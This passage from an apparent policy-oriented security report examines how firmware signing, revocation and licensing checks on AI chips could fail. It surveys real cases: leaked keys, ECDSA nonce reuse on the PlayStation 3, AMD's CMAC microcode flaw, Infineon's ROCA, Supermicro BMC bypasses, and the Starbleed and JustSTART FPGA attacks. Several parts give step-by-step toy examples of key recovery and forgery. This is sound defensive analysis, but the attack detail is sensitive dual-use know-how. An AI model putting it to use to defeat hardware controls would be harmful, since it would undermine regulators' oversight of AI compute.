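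Miners later found ways around the limiter that did not depend on Nvidia's mistake. One mining program raised the speed of limited cards to 70 per cent of normal. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reports that the mining company NiceHash claimed a full unlock on some cards in May 2022. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that testers confirmed it on the RTX 3080 Ti, while users of other models had mixed results. Petrie expects an offline licence to be simpler than the mining limiter because it would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. That would remove one source of error, but a licence check would be just as vulnerable to a mistaken release.

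Microsoft also signed a start-up module that lets an attacker bypass Secure Boot, according to Matrosov and Pagani. They say that basically every device trusts the certificate behind the signature.

An ordinary bug can have the same effect, since the flawed version stays usable until somebody raises the rollback counter past it. Even the latest version may be unsafe. Binarly estimates from its own data that about 20 per cent of firmware updates contain at least two or three vulnerabilities that are already public. Petrie recommends that independent auditors and researchers attack the licensing firmware before its release, partly because manufacturers have an incentive to build it cheaply and disturb their customers as little as possible.

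### Why revocation fails in the field

To revoke a leaked firmware signing key completely, the parties would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer creates a new key pair and signs a clean copy of the firmware with the new private key.
2. It sends each chip an instruction to accept the new public key. The instruction needs a signature from a key that the thief does not have, usually one higher in the chain.
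3. The owner installs the clean firmware and restarts the chip.
4. The chip permanently blocks the old key, for example by blowing a fuse. If it did so before step 3, it would have no firmware that it could run.
5. The manufacturer adds the old key to a public revocation list, and verifiers download the list.
6. The regulator asks every chip for an attestation that it now rejects the old key.

Intel's Boot Guard relies on a hash of the PC maker's key that is stored in fuses, so nobody can replace it after a leak. Matrosov and Pagani say this is why current devices remain vulnerable to leaks from years ago. In 2023, Binarly was still finding Intel and Supermicro devices that relied on a Boot Guard key leaked with Lenovo firmware in 2022. A chip designer can avoid the problem by leaving room in the fuses for replacement keys. The product brief that Petrie quotes lists key revocation among the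 functions of the H100's external security chip, which suggests that Nvidia has planned for this at least in part.

The Platform Key behind PKfail can be replaced, but Binarly's *BRLY-2024-005* (2024) states that this must be done on every affected device. The lists of trusted software also need replacing, because an intruder may already have changed them. Intel responded that its affected products were no longer supported. Supermicro said it had fixed the problem in its latest firmware, but each owner still had to install the update.

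Revocation lists can be incomplete or late. In July 2024, Microsoft published an update that blocked modules with a known Secure Boot bypass. The list kept by the UEFI Forum, an industry body, served as the reference for other systems but did not include the update. According to Matrosov and Pagani, devices that relied on the forum's list could still run modules that Microsoft had blocked for about six months after the update.

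Compatibility is another obstacle. Windows still accepts many old driver certificates so that an expired certificate does not disable a working computer. Microsoft must approve newer drivers, but it made an exception for those signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Both stolen Nvidia certificates qualified, one by two days. ThreatDown suggested that Microsoft might hesitate to block them because doing so could also block legitimate Nvidia drivers. Cisco Talos' *Old certificate, new signature* found thousands of malicious drivers that used the same exception with certificates from various companies. Microsoft blocked the certificates Talos identified.

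Talos also describes a case close to the problem of a cheating chip owner. Somebody altered the driver of a commercial program, PrimoCache, to remove its copy protection, which invalidated the original signature. They then signed the altered driver with a certificate issued to an unrelated company in Shenzhen. Windows displayed a warning in the signature details but ran the driver. Any trusted company's key would have worked, because Windows did not check whether that company had written the program.

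Most of these repairs assume that the owner wants them. After the 2023 breach, MSI urged its users to download firmware only from its official website. This advice helps users who fear criminals, but an owner who wants to run altered firmware would ignore it. Such an owner can also refuse the update in step 3 or keep the chips offline, where no instruction or revocation list can reach them. A regulator could respond by withholding new licences from any chip that has not attested to the repair. This works if the regulator acts before the owner obtains the key, but withholding licences has no effect once the owner has installed forged firmware that does not check for them.

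### Protecting the signing process

Since revocation is unreliable, it is better to prevent leaks. The usual protection is a hardware security module, a device that stores a private key and signs files on request. A key that never leaves the module cannot end up in an update package, where Clevo's was found. The CERT Coordination Center notes that PC makers are expected to use such modules for their Platform Keys, but Matrosov and Pagani found private keys that companies had stored without encryption or with easily guessed passwords.

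A module protects much less against an intruder who gains control of the computer that sends it files. The intruder can submit altered firmware and receive a valid signature without seeing the key. That signature works on every chip that accepts the key, even after the manufacturer has removed the intruder. An insider with permission to sign could do the same. A module would not have stopped driver 470.05 either, because Nvidia signed and released it through its normal process.

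A public log addresses hidden signatures by listing all the firmware that a manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer can add entries but not delete them. Web browsers such as Chrome already require website certificates to be logged. If chips or verifiers rejected unlogged firmware, a thief would have to publish the hash of the forged file, and the manufacturer could notice an entry that it had not made. The chip could still run the file in the meantime. An offline chip also could not check the log and would have to rely on a signed receipt, so the key that signs receipts would become another target. Because Nvidia itself released driver 470.05, a log would have listed it like any other driver, and someone would still have had to examine the file to discover what it did.

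### Approval by several parties

Petrie proposes requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, to sign each licence. A thief would then have to steal more than one key.

Suppose that three regulators each hold a key, that a licence needs any two signatures, and that each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. (The 5 per cent is illustrative, since the known leaks do not give a rate.) The rule fails if at least two keys are stolen. The probability of losing exactly two is 3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95, or 0.7125 per cent, and the probability of losing all three is 0.05^3, or 0.0125 per cent. The total is 0.725 per cent a year, about a seventh of the risk with a single holder.

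Requiring all three signatures would reduce the risk to 0.0125 per cent, but any one regulator could block every licence by refusing to sign or accidentally destroying its key. If only two were required, licences could still be issued without the third regulator.

The 0.725 per cent figure applies to a single year that starts with three uncompromised keys. A stolen key remains stolen, so the risk accumulates unless the holders replace their keys. Over a chip's assumed working life of three years, each holder has a 14.3 per cent chance of losing its key, and a two-of-three rule has a 5.5 per cent chance of failing. If all the holders replace their keys every year and the chips reject the old ones, the chance of failure falls to 2.2 per cent. Much of the benefit of requiring several signatures therefore depends on revocation, which has worked badly in practice.

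The calculation also assumes that losses are independent. The same attacker may go after several holders. Bloomberg Law's *Lapsus$ Hackers' Corporate Exploits Draw US Cyber Board Scrutiny* (2023) reports that Lapsus$ was accused of attacking both Microsoft and Nvidia, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024) reports that the group often used access to one victim to break into others. Holders may also share a supplier. When Binarly found Intel and Supermicro devices with the same leaked Boot Guard key, it suspected that Intel had been generating keys for its customers. Three regulators that bought the same model of security module, or hired the same contractor to run it, could lose their keys together.

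Even a small shared risk makes the two-of-three rule much more likely to fail. If each holder's total risk stays at 5 per cent a year, but that includes a 1 per cent chance of an event that exposes all three keys at once, the probability of failure is about 1.5 per cent, roughly double the earlier figure. Holders can reduce the shared risk by using different equipment, staff and suppliers, and by working in different countries. They also have to examine what they sign, because if all of them rely on the manufacturer's assurance that a file is safe, three signatures give no more protection against a faulty release than one.

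Petrie's design has a gap that additional regulators cannot close. A chip needs the regulator's public key to check a licence, and Petrie puts that key inside the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. Someone with the manufacturer's signing key can replace the regulator's public key with their own, sign the modified firmware, and issue themselves any number of licences. They could also remove the licence check. The real regulators' keys would still be safe, but the chip would no longer use them.

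If the manufacturer also has a 5 per cent annual risk of losing its key, a system with one regulator has a 9.75 per cent annual risk of failure. Replacing the single regulator with a two-of-three rule lowers this to 5.7 per cent. Adding more regulators cannot bring it below 5 per cent, because theft of the manufacturer's key is enough by itself to make the system fail. Applying a separate two-of-three rule to the firmware as well would reduce the total to 1.4 per cent, again assuming independence.

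A designer could program the boot ROM of future chips to refuse firmware without enough signatures. For chips already in use, the manufacturer could instead use threshold signing, which splits its existing private key into shares from which the holders jointly compute an ordinary signature. The chips would accept this signature without modification. But anyone who copied the key before it was split could still sign firmware alone.

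## Flawed signature schemes

A device can accept forgeries even if its manufacturer guards the signing key perfectly, because the signature scheme may contain a mistake. Without having to steal a key, people have found such mistakes in how Sony created signatures, which hash AMD chose, how Infineon generated keys, and which parts of a file Supermicro chose to hash.

### Repeated random numbers in the PlayStation 3

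The RSA signature in the earlier toy example depended only on the file and the private key. ECDSA, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves, also needs a new random number for every signature. Call the private key *d*, the hash of the file *z* and the random number *k*, and let *n* be a large prime that everyone knows. The signer uses *k* to compute a number *r*, through a calculation on the curve that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. The signer then computes

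*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

and attaches *r* and *s* to the file as its signature. Here *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* mod *n*. An outsider knows *r*, *s* and *z*, but this leaves one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*.

Now suppose that the signer uses the same *k* for two files. Both signatures then contain the same *r*, so anyone who compares them can see the repetition. Multiplying each equation by *k* gives

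*s*₁*k* = *z*₁ + *rd* mod *n*
*s*₂*k* = *z*₂ + *rd* mod *n*

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *d*, and the rest is school algebra:

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂) mod *n*
*d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁)/*r* mod *n*

As an example with small numbers, suppose *n* = 23 and two signatures share *r* = 9. The first file has hash 4 and *s* = 18, and the second has hash 10 and *s* = 10.

- The random number is *k* = (4 − 10)/(18 − 10) = −6/8. Mod 23, −6 equals 17, and dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 8 × 3 = 24 leaves 1. So *k* = 17 × 3 = 51, which leaves 5.
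- The private key is *d* = (18 × 5 − 4)/9 = 86/9. Mod 23, 86 equals 17, and dividing by 9 is the same as multiplying by 18. So *d* = 17 × 18 = 306, which leaves 7.
- The attacker can now sign anything. For a new file with the hash 15, *s* = (15 + 9 × 7)/5 = 78/5, which is 11 mod 23, and the pair (9, 11) is a valid signature.

In practice *n* is usually at least 256 bits long, but a computer still does this arithmetic instantly, so longer keys don't protect against a repeated *k*.

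Sony designed the PlayStation 3, a games console, to run only software that Sony had signed. In *Console Hacking 2010*, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) compared the security of consoles and similar devices. By their count, the PlayStation 3 lasted four years before hackers broke it, and no other device with a known date lasted more than one year. They attributed this partly to Sony having let owners run Linux, since hackers took an interest only after Sony withdrew that option. They then announced that they had calculated Sony's private key, which was possible because Sony had used a constant where ECDSA requires a random number.

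The group could calculate the private key from signatures that Sony had published. Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* (2010) reported that the group had made the console reveal the key, but a console needs only the public key to check signatures. In an online discussion, Grieu quoted a comment that the constant *k* differed between keys but stayed the same across software versions signed with the same key. Sony's programmers may have thought that *k* was a fixed part of the key.

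Four days after the talk, the hacker George Hotz published the console's root key. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011), anyone could use the key to sign code that the console would treat as Sony's own. Bushing and colleagues noted that Sony had by then sold over 35 million consoles. Correcting the signing program could protect only new keys, because anyone could still calculate the old ones from the old signatures.

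On AI chips this mistake would be most dangerous in attestation, where the chip itself makes the signatures and the owner can request as many as they like. If a chip signs its reports with ECDSA and ever repeats *k* under the same key, the owner can calculate that key without opening the chip. Random-number hardware sometimes fails. For example, AMD has acknowledged that some forms of a random-number instruction on its Zen 5 processors may return zero too often while reporting success.

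A designer can avoid dependence on random numbers by using a fixed rule to calculate *k* from the private key *d* and the file. A standard for doing this was published in 2013. *k* must still stay secret, since anyone who learns it for a single signature can calculate *d*, and researchers have done this by observing memory traffic. A regulator can also check the reports it collects for repeated values of *r* with almost no effort. But the owner can search many more reports and may find a repetition first.

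### AMD's unsuitable hash

Microcode is the set of instructions inside a processor that determines how it carries out ordinary program instructions. AMD can correct errors in it by releasing signed patches. Each patch contains an RSA public key and a signature, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains. The processor hashes the public key and compares the result with a 128-bit value that AMD burned into the chip, which takes up less space than the 2,048-bit key. If the values match, the processor treats the key as AMD's and uses it to check the signature.

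This arrangement is safe only if nobody can find a different public key with the same hash. Signatures also need the hash function to be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can find any two inputs with the same hash. An attacker who could create a harmless file and a harmful file with the same hash might get the manufacturer to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the harmful one.

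AMD used AES-CMAC, a message authentication code, instead of a hash function. AES-CMAC gives no protection against people who have the key. A toy version shows why. The checksum starts at 0, and the file is processed one number at a time. Each step adds the next number to the checksum to get a total *x*, computes 7*x* + 3, and keeps the last digit as the new checksum. The secret key is the pair (7, 3).

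- A genuine file contains the numbers 4 and 8. The first step turns 4 into 31 and keeps 1. The second adds 8 to get 9, turns that into 66 and keeps 6, which is the checksum.
- An attacker wants the file to begin with 5. The first step turns 5 into 38 and keeps 8. The attacker needs the next total to be 9 again, so the second number must be 1.
- The altered file, 5 and 1, has the same checksum, 6.

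The attacker could choose the 1 only because the key revealed the total at each step. With a proper hash function, there is no known way to use the intermediate values to reach a chosen result, even though anyone can calculate them.

Every affected processor must contain the same CMAC key, since each has to calculate the same value for AMD's public key. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces the explanation by the Google researchers who found the flaw. They pointed out that extracting the key from one processor, for instance with an electron microscope, would compromise all the others. They extracted the key from an old Zen 1 processor and recognised it as the one used in a worked example in a public US government standard. AMD had reused this key until at least Zen 4. The researchers used it to forge public keys that matched the burned-in value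 and to make a patch with the same signature as a genuine one.

Some readers were astonished that AMD had used an example key in a real product. Solar Designer replied that AMD apparently did not realise the key had to be secret, and would probably not have chosen CMAC otherwise. This explanation is more useful to a chip designer, because even a secret key would only have delayed the attack until somebody extracted it from one chip.

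Google reported the flaw in September 2024 and disclosed it in February 2025 as CVE-2024-56161. About two weeks before the disclosure, the PC maker ASUS had mentioned the fix on its website. Google's first advisory, which Openwall (2025) reproduces, listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected. AMD added Zen 5 in April 2025. The affected processors include the EPYC line used in servers. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of real attacks.

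An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine to load a false patch. This is a real obstacle to attacks on an ordinary company, but a data-centre owner who wants to deceive a regulator already has those rights. AMD warns that malicious microcode could remove the protection of SEV-SNP, its confidential computing system for CPUs. This matters for AI verification because a regulator relies on the CPU for evidence about the GPU's host. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes an Nvidia reference design for AI data centres that combines CPU and GPU isolation.

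AMD replaced the CMAC calculation with a secure hash function. It also updated the Secure Processor, a separate controller inside the chip, so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load a patch. A customer can confirm the repair through the SEV-SNP attestation report, and a regulator could reject reports from unrepaired machines.

The repair still depends on the owner installing it. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix requires new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating-system update. Machines without that firmware cannot load microcode in the new signature format, so they stay on older microcode. In *The Angry Path to Zen*, Kollenda describes using unpatched AMD systems to write and study custom microcode after the repair was available.

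### Infineon's predictable primes

Weak key generation can expose a private key even if its owner never signs anything. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. In the toy example, the product was 33, so the primes were 3 and 11. The primes used in practice have hundreds of digits, and the scheme is safe only if they are also unpredictable.

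In October 2017, Matúš Nemec and colleagues published ROCA, an attack on keys generated by security chips from the German company Infineon. A sound key generator picks large random numbers until it finds a prime. Infineon's software saved time by using a formula that never produced multiples of small primes, but the formula also ruled out most of the primes that a random search could have found.

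For example, the product of the four smallest primes, 2, 3, 5 and 7, is 210. A large random prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but Infineon's formula allowed only the 12 that powers of 65,537 can leave. The formula also involved many more small primes, which narrowed the choice far more severely and left so few possibilities that a known factoring method became practical.

The product of two such primes also leaves one of the same 12 remainders, so a public key contains evidence of the flaw. The researchers released a test that detects weak keys almost instantly. A regulator could run such a test on the public key of every chip it has registered.

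Calculating a private key took more work. The researchers estimated that a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 100 years on one processor core, or $20,000 to $40,000 on rented computers. An attacker had to calculate each key separately, so hiding a thousand smuggled chips with 2,048-bit keys would have cost their owner up to $20–40 million at 2017 prices, which a state could afford but a small smuggler could not. For 1,024-bit keys, the worst case was below $100 each, or less than $100,000 for a thousand chips.

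The flaw affected standard security chips (TPMs), login tokens and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. It had been present since at least 2012, in products that passed American and European security certification. Infineon's customers could update the software or generate keys elsewhere, and Estonia moved its cards to elliptic-curve keys. The old keys remained unsafe, so each user had to replace them.

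Replacing the key would be much harder on an AI chip like the H100, which stores its device key in fuses. If a factory generated weak device keys, the regulator would have to stop trusting reports from the affected chips or find another way to identify those chips.

### Supermicro's incomplete check

Even a sound signature protects only the data that is hashed. The US server maker Supermicro let the firmware file determine which data was hashed.

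The flaw was in the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on a server's motherboard. It runs separately from the main processor and lets administrators manage the server remotely, even when it is shut down, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware*. An administrator can upload new firmware for the BMC, which is meant to install it only if Supermicro has signed it. According to *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), the BMC checks this by taking the public key from its current firmware, reading a table in the uploaded file that lists the regions to hash, hashing those regions in order, and comparing the result with the signature.

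The earlier toy file contained 13, 6 and 19 and had the hash 5. The 6, in second position, was the limit on the chip's connections. If the file also has an empty fourth position and a table listing positions 1, 2 and 3 as the ones to hash, the owner can copy the 6 into position 4, write 9 in position 2, and change the table to 1, 4 and 3. The chip still adds 13, 6 and 19, gets the hash 5, and accepts Supermicro's genuine signature, but it then runs the file with a limit of 9.

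Nvidia's security researchers found the first version of this flaw, which Supermicro disclosed and patched in January 2025. The patch restricted where the listed regions could lie. The BMC used the first table it found, so Ivanov, who works for Binarly, got around the patch by placing a false table ahead of the real one. He also found a similar flaw on a motherboard with a hardware root of trust. The altered operating system ran there even with the protection on, because at start-up the hardware checked only the bootloader, which loads the operating system.

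Supermicro's second set of patches required the table to be in a fixed place and one of the listed regions to include that place. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reports that Binarly defeated these patches too. On one motherboard, a region a single byte long was enough to satisfy the new rule. The third set, from January 2026, required the important regions to be in fixed locations, and Ivanov considers the flaw repaired. The repair took Supermicro more than a year. However, on one of the two motherboards he examined, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, so someone with full control of that system might be able to bypass it.

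Ivanov recalls that when Supermicro was earlier warned about its test keys, it replied that another check authenticated the firmware with production keys. The new flaws defeated that check, so having one safeguard is a poor reason to leave a known weakness in another.

Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that an attacker could take over the BMC completely, gain access to the server's main operating system, and keep control after a restart. AI servers also contain BMCs. Altered BMC firmware could help the owner interfere with location or reporting software on the host, but it would not give the owner a GPU's device key or let the GPU sign false hashes. Ivanov tested general-purpose motherboards, so his results do not show that any particular AI server was vulnerable, though he says that a wide range of Supermicro products use one of the two flawed methods.

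The BMC may become more important for AI governance. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a replacement for it could act as a "guarantee processor", which would monitor an AI chip's use and check compliance with agreed rules. They think this would add verification to existing hardware without waiting for a new chip. If the replacement had a flaw like Supermicro's, the owner could replace the verification program.

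### Repair, reach and discovery

| Flaw | Can the manufacturer repair it? | Does it reach every device? | Would a review or test have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random number (PlayStation 3) | It can correct the signing program, but must replace the exposed keys | Yes, every console that accepts an exposed key | Yes. Comparing two signatures is enough |
| Unsuitable hash (AMD) | Yes, through a firmware update that the owner must install | Yes, every affected processor without the update | A review by a cryptographer should have. A test of correct output would not |
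| Weak key generation (Infineon) | It can correct the software, but users must replace existing keys | Yes, if the chip generated its own RSA keys, though the attacker pays for each key | A review of the formula or a statistical test could have. Certification did not |
| Incomplete coverage (Supermicro) | Yes, though it took three rounds | Yes, all products with the flawed check | A review should have. A test would have had to alter the table as well as the contents |

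Ordinary tests check whether a device accepts genuine files, rejects damaged ones and calculates the right answers for standard inputs. All four products could have passed such tests, because Sony's signatures were valid, AMD's processors calculated CMAC correctly, Infineon's product generated true primes, and Supermicro's controllers rejected files with simple alterations. The key that AMD used is an example published in a standard for programmers to check their calculations against.

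Outside researchers found all four flaws without the manufacturers' design documents. Google's team first had to figure out how AMD's update process worked. Secrecy therefore delayed discovery but did not prevent it, and a state with the same skills would have no reason to publish its findings. FPGAs (chips whose circuits a user sets after manufacture) similarly lacked outside review, and some had flaws in the checks on their configuration files.

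### Formal verification and open designs

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets a precise specification for every possible input. Testing, by contrast, can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible firmware files. Programmers have used formal verification for cryptographic code in web browsers and for a small operating-system core, so verifying a chip's signature check is realistic.

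The benefit of a proof depends on the specification. For Supermicro's controllers, an engineer might have specified that the check accepts a file only if the signature matches the hash of the listed regions. The flawed program met that specification, so a proof would have succeeded without exposing the flaw. A better specification is that the hash must cover every byte the controller will run, in the place where it will run. An attempt to prove that the program met this specification would have failed and shown the engineer why.

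The other cases have the same difficulty. A proof that AMD's processors calculate CMAC correctly does not show that CMAC is a suitable hash. Cryptographers also have no proof that SHA-256 resists collisions, and rely on it because many experts have tried and failed to find a collision. A proof that an ECDSA signing program is correct usually assumes that the hardware supplies good random numbers, and that assumption would be false on a processor that returned zeros and reported success. Key generation needs a specification of how the primes should be distributed as well as a proof that they are prime.

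Open designs let outsiders examine the specification and the circuits. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, that chip makers can build into CPUs and GPUs. OpenTitan, which the non-profit lowRISC manages with Google and other partners, is an open-source design for a security chip, or for a security block within a larger chip. If AMD had published the design of its microcode check, a cryptographer could have spotted the misuse of CMAC from the description alone. Publishing a design does not ensure that a competent person reviews it, so a regulator would have to pay for reviews.

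Petrie and Aarne's proposal requires openness because rival states would need confidence that the hardware has no backdoor. They suggest placing separate open blocks inside an otherwise proprietary chip, since verification circuits spread throughout the chip would be hard to audit. Auditors would still need to know whether the closed parts of the chip could read an open block's keys, start before it, or bypass its decision.

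A regulator would also have to confirm that the finished chip matches the published design. The manufacturer could alter the circuits, leave a test mode on, or set the fuses wrongly, and reviewing the source files would reveal none of this. Inspecting a sample of chips under a microscope could help, but it would destroy those chips and reveal little about the rest if the manufacturer had treated them differently. The manufacturer would normally still hold the signing keys.

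If Nvidia, AMD and other companies all adopted the same open root of trust, a flaw in it could produce a class break across their products, and a flaw in its boot ROM would be permanent. But a shared design would also justify spending much more on review and proof than any one company might spend alone, so it is probably still the better choice for verification. Even a complete proof assumes that the circuits carry out each step as designed, and an owner can violate that assumption by disturbing the chip's voltage during the signature check.

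## Breaks of authenticated configuration in FPGAs

The circuits of an FPGA depend on a bitstream, a configuration file that the chip loads when it starts. In authenticated configuration, the chip loads a bitstream only after checking that an approved party produced it.

Companies build FPGAs into routers, medical devices, aircraft and military equipment, and they want to stop whoever holds the finished product from copying or altering the design. The main FPGA makers introduced encrypted bitstreams around 2000, and researchers have been attacking them for much of the time since. This makes FPGAs the closest well-studied comparison for AI chips under compute verification. In both cases, a complex and often expensive chip has to reject files that its owner wants to load. The best-documented attacks are on chips from Xilinx, which AMD bought in 2022.

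### From configuration file to running circuit

Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so they reload the bitstream from a separate memory chip each time they start. The owner can read that memory chip or replace it. A block of fixed circuits called the configuration engine handles the loading. On Xilinx's 7-Series, an encrypted bitstream goes through these steps:

1. The engine reads an unencrypted header, which switches on decryption and gives a starting value and the length of the encrypted part.
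2. The engine decrypts the rest piece by piece. It uses a secret AES key that the product's maker stored in the chip's fuses or in a battery-powered memory.
3. The decrypted data begins with the key for a message authentication code, followed by commands for the engine. The engine carries out each command as it arrives.
4. Most of the remaining data describes the circuits. The engine writes it into the fabric, the grid of programmable logic that will do the chip's work.
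5. At the end, the engine calculates the authentication code of everything it has decrypted and compares it with the code in the file. If they match, the engine starts the circuits. If they differ, it resets the chip.

Engineers can normally read a design back out of the chip for debugging, but the engine blocks this when encryption is on.

The comparison in step 5 prevents an altered design from running, but by then the engine has already executed the commands in step 3.

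### Starbleed

In *The Unpatchable Silicon*, Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) used this order of steps to decrypt and forge bitstreams on the 7-Series and the older Virtex-6, in an attack known as Starbleed. They altered a command in an encrypted bitstream so that the engine copied 32 bits of the decrypted design into a register, a small store inside the chip. The authentication code no longer matched, so the chip reset. But this register normally holds the address from which the chip restarts, so it has to keep its contents through a reset, and anyone with access to a configuration port can read it. They repeated the process until they had the whole design.

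The researchers could change an encrypted command without ever learning the AES key because Xilinx used cipher block chaining, a common method that links each encrypted block to the one before. In a toy version with single digits, the chip decrypts a digit by looking it up in a secret table, adding the previous encrypted digit, and keeping the last digit of the sum.

- Suppose that the encrypted file contains 8 followed by 7, and that the table turns 7 into 4. The chip adds 8 to 4, gets 12, and keeps 2.
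- The owner changes the 8 to 9. The chip now gets 13 and keeps 3. The owner has raised the decrypted digit by one without knowing anything about the table.
- The chip also has to decrypt the digit that used to be 8, and the result is now unpredictable. The owner must therefore choose a place where this does no harm.

In Xilinx's format, the damage fell on the block that held the authentication key, which the engine did not treat as a command.

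A chip that decrypts on request can also help its owner encrypt. Suppose the last digit of a forged file should decrypt to 5. The owner picks any encrypted digit, say 7, and learns from the chip that the table turns it into 4. The encrypted digit before it must then be 1, because 4 + 1 = 5. The owner uses the chip again to find what the table gives for 1, chooses the digit before that in the same way, and works back to the beginning of the file. The owner can also set the starting value, because it is in the unencrypted header.

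For a forged file to succeed in step 5, the owner also needed the key for the authentication code. Xilinx had put that key inside the encrypted part of the file, and nothing else protected it. An owner who could encrypt could choose a new key, include it in the file and calculate a matching code, so breaking the encryption also broke the authentication.

Ender and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a Kintex-7, an Artix-7 and a Virtex-6. They concluded that every 7-Series device was vulnerable, because Xilinx's documentation describes no differences between their configuration engines. On the Virtex-6, two of every 32 bits remained hidden. Reading 32 bits took 7.9 milliseconds, so reading the whole Kintex-7 design took 3 hours and 42 minutes. They estimate that other 7-Series models would take between 18 minutes and about 26 hours. They needed an ordinary microcontroller board and access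 to a configuration port, far less than attacks that use power measurements or lasers require.

Forging a complete bitstream takes as long as decrypting one, though a small change takes less. If each of 10,000 chips had its own AES key, forging a Kintex-7 bitstream for every one would take roughly 37,000 hours in total. An owner with 100 controllers could attack 100 chips at a time and finish in a little over two weeks. If the product's maker had used one key for all the chips, the owner would have to do the work only once. Ender and colleagues call a shared key a tempting choice for manufacturers because it makes keys much easier to manage.

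The researchers told Xilinx about the flaw on 24 September 2019, and the company confirmed it the next day. Xilinx also confirmed that it could not patch the flaw without changing the silicon. Users can reprogram an FPGA's fabric but not its configuration engine, which consists of fixed circuits. The 7-Series then brought in about 35 per cent of Xilinx's revenue, and FPGAs can remain in use for decades.

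For existing products, Ender and colleagues suggest making the design harder to understand, or adding a circuit to the board that cuts the power when it detects the attack. Neither would help a regulator much, because an owner can load a different design without understanding the original, and can remove the circuit from the board.

As with Supermicro's controllers, a formal proof that the chip met its specification would not have revealed the flaw, because Xilinx's documentation described the behaviour that made it possible. The researchers suggest testing a model of the chip against a separate security rule, for example that decrypted data must never reach a configuration register. Xilinx's engineers could have written that rule without foreseeing this attack.

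### JustSTART

In UltraScale and UltraScale+, the families after the 7-Series, Xilinx offered RSA signatures as well as encryption. Fuses in the chip hold a hash of the product maker's public key, and other fuses can require encryption, RSA authentication or both. With RSA, the chip is supposed to check the signed part of the bitstream before decrypting it or executing its commands, which should prevent Starbleed.

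In *JustSTART*, Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) tested the configuration engines of the old and new families by fuzzing, which means feeding a system large numbers of generated inputs and watching for unexpected behaviour. Most earlier hardware fuzzing required the design's source code, but this team had only finished chips and incomplete documentation.

The team's program built valid bitstreams, varied selected bits, and recalculated the checksums, encryption and signatures where necessary. Purely random files would have revealed little, because the engine rejects malformed ones. After each test, the program read the engine's registers. The researchers decided in advance which register values would count as a "crash", their word for any suspicious state, and then examined the crashes by hand. They wrote 71 fuzzers and ran about 83 million tests in roughly two weeks, using 15 boards for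 the 7-Series and one for UltraScale+. The tests produced 1,677 crashes.

Researchers used a fuzzer to look for a way around RSA authentication. They set the fuse that makes this authentication compulsory and signed their bitstreams with the wrong key, so the chip should not have started. Near the end of each bitstream they inserted three commands, each with 32 possible values. Trying all 32³ = 32,768 combinations took 17 hours. The chip started with two of the combinations, which differed only in the order of two commands.

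The vulnerability arises because the chip loads a design into the fabric, where it will later run, before checking its signature. The chip needs the whole design to verify the signature, and a separate buffer would take up too much space. A command at the end of the bitstream starts the check, but the signature does not cover this command. An attacker can therefore replace it with the usual start-up commands, and the chip runs the design without performing the RSA calculation, which was itself sound.

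This attack is easier to repeat than Starbleed. Because the chip never uses the approved public key, one altered bitstream should work on every chip of the same model and settings, whichever company's key is in the fuses. The attacker then only has to load a file onto each chip.

AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) confirms that devices are vulnerable if they use RSA authentication without enforcing encryption, and recommends also setting the fuse that makes encryption compulsory. This works because the command that starts the RSA check also starts decryption, so an attacker who removes it leaves the fabric with encrypted data instead of a working design. AMD adds that the encryption key needs no special handling if the design is not secret.

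Encryption alone is not enough either. The fuzzers also rediscovered the basic Starbleed flaw on UltraScale+ chips that did not enforce RSA, after about 20 million tests over eight days. A checksum on every eighth word still makes it harder for an attacker to read out the design, but the engine executes altered commands before it detects the change. The product's maker has to enforce both RSA and encryption to block the two attacks.

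Even a careful customer might not have set these fuses. Ender and colleagues cite a US Defense Department report on FPGA security that recommends authentication alone to stop an adversary from swapping the bitstream, and they describe the official documentation as scattered and inconsistent. An AI chip's manufacturer should therefore set such fuses before delivery, and a regulator should ask for an attestation of their state.

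JustSTART also undermined a remedy that the Starbleed paper had recommended, which was to load a small, authenticated bitstream containing a new decryption engine that would then load the real design. If somebody found a flaw in the new engine, its maker could replace it. But the small bitstream needs only authentication, the setting that JustSTART defeats on UltraScale chips. Putting most of a protection in replaceable logic still seems sensible, as long as the fixed check that authenticates it works.

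Hardware speed limited the tests. One UltraScale+ board could try up to about 2.1 million (2²¹) bitstreams a day, so testing every value of a single 32-bit register would take 2,048 days. Someone with 10,000 chips could split the work and finish in about five hours, assuming the same speed per chip. The researchers also tried to extend JustSTART to break the encryption, but failed. This is mildly reassuring, but they mostly tested single registers and short command sequences, so longer combinations remain largely unexplored.

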